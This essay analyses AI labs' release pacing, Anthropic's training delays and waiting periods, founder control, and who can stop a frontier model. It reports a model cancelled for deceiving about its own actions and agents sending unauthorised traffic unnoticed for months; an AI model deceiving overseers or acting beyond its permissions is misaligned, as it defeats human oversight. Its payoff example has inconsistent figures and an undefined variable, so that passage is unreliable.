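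Later that month OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive about its own actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company giving up a release over safety. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to drop the model, because one that misleads its users is a bad product.

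On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time.

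Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, took the difference as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

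Tech Trenches is sceptical of both measures, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Anthropic also released the models that earn money now, Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. But it had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

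Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day of the announcement. MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, although they did not panic.

Anthropic held the first Claude back for at least six months, while the 2026 delays of known length lasted from two weeks to about four months. Founders can impose delays of these lengths, but no company has yet lost its lead because of a 2026 delay.

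### The listing-day pledge

On November 19, the day Anthropic went public, Amodei pledged that the company would not give in to "business or political pressure". A few weeks earlier, the company had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

The warning makes the pledge easier to keep, because investors who bought shares after reading it would struggle to argue that the company misled them if it later slowed down. However, the warning does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The third version of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this change. Without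 that commitment, outsiders have no agreed point at which they could say that Amodei had given in.

The business pressure on Anthropic will grow, because it owes most of its computing bill even if it slows down. The company has resisted political pressure better than business pressure, losing the Pentagon as a customer rather than dropping its two bans. But keeping those bans hurt the company much less than falling behind would.

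### Whether a slowdown suits the leader

Many critics think Amodei wants a slowdown because Anthropic is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but objects to letting the leading company set the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the cost of complying with such rules would drive out smaller companies.

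A rival might refuse a joint slowdown if it expects to gain more by racing. Suppose the market is worth 100 points, and a slowdown would leave the leader with 70 and the rival with 30. If both race, the risk of disaster lowers each company's payoff by 30 points, so the rival does better by racing only if it expects to win more than 60 points of the market.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. In October, Politico reported that the company had been showing Congress a draft bill. Under the draft, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more, including a waiting period, compulsory testing and freedom for states to go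 further.

Amodei's defenders can reply that his proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so startups would not have to comply until they got close. It would also bind Anthropic first, and it could be right even if it suits him. Altman, who was behind, also supported a slower pace.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the company with the best model could slow development on its own by no longer using that model to develop frontier AI while letting everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was, and the others would catch up. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and offered this as a test of whether companies that ask for one mean it. Once a rival took the lead, however, the frontier would stay still only if the new leader followed the same rule.

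Anthropic's two-week waiting period is a weak form of Howard's rule. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says the race to the top works better for a company that is leading. He concedes that it still works to some extent for one that isn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this concession as a reason for Anthropic to stop trying so hard to be first.

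The other objection is that founders who control the votes can hardly say they are powerless. Investors can't dismiss Musk or Zuckerberg for slowing down, and Amodei needs only three of his co-founders to win an ordinary shareholder vote. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors exists partly to protect decisions to slow down.

In the example, the expected loss of 15 covers only the company's own losses, although a disaster would mostly hurt other people. A founder who cares about them might put the loss at 30. Slowing against a racing rival would then be worth 0 and racing −10, so the founder should slow down alone. Shareholders interested only in returns would still race. Founder control therefore matters a great deal to this decision, because it lets the founder count harms that investors would leave out.

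The founders' best reply is that control over one company gives them no control over the others. If rivals would build the same model at nearly the same time, c is close to zero, and doubling c changes little. The Mythos case suggests that c isn't always so small. While Anthropic held the model back, selected organisations could use it to find weaknesses in their software, and rivals who caught up later couldn't take that head start away. A delay in training is harder to defend on these grounds unless the company uses the time to learn something about safety and then shares it.

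### Who can say no

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who could order a company to stop, but they do not say how fast is too fast. They put three questions to every company. The first is who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for letting it go ahead. The second is who outside the company checks that decision, and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

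They count an answer as valid only if it includes a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used its stop can say so and still pass.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who inside can stop a model | Amodei, or the board | Altman or his delegate, or the Foundation's safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs |
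| Who has used that power | Management, to delay training and releases | Management, to pause training and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Who checks from outside | METR, which can publish but can't stop anything | Evaluators with the same access, as Altman promised |
| What happens if AI outruns the checks | A 14-day wait | A proposed limit, with no figure yet |

Anthropic and OpenAI both do fairly well on the first question, because their founders have the authority to say no and have used it. But nobody has reported that Anthropic's board or OpenAI's safety committee has ever stopped anything.

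Neither company has a good answer to the second. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues list three things that bank supervisors have and his evaluators lack: pay that the bank can't cut off, a known procedure for getting from a question to an order, and the power to act. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But according to The American Conservative, Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to avoid a dispute with Anthropic.

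On the third, Anthropic at least has a rule, but its 14-day wait is probably too short. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would roughly have covered the gap. The need for a long enough wait is also growing. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capabilities on well-specified tasks at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has finished checking. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, with a rule about what the team must finish before the next step.

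The test has limits, because a named person with the power to stop a model can still make a bad decision, and nobody can stop a system that has escaped technical control. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also concedes that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract that allowed the stop, and that the strongest measures should begin only once enough companies have signed.

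At first, a company would only have to publish who holds each power, who can overrule them, and how much time it spends on building and on checking. This requires no antitrust exemption or agreement with rivals, and it reveals little about the models. A founder may have good reasons not to slow down alone, but they don't apply here because publishing this information doesn't slow development.
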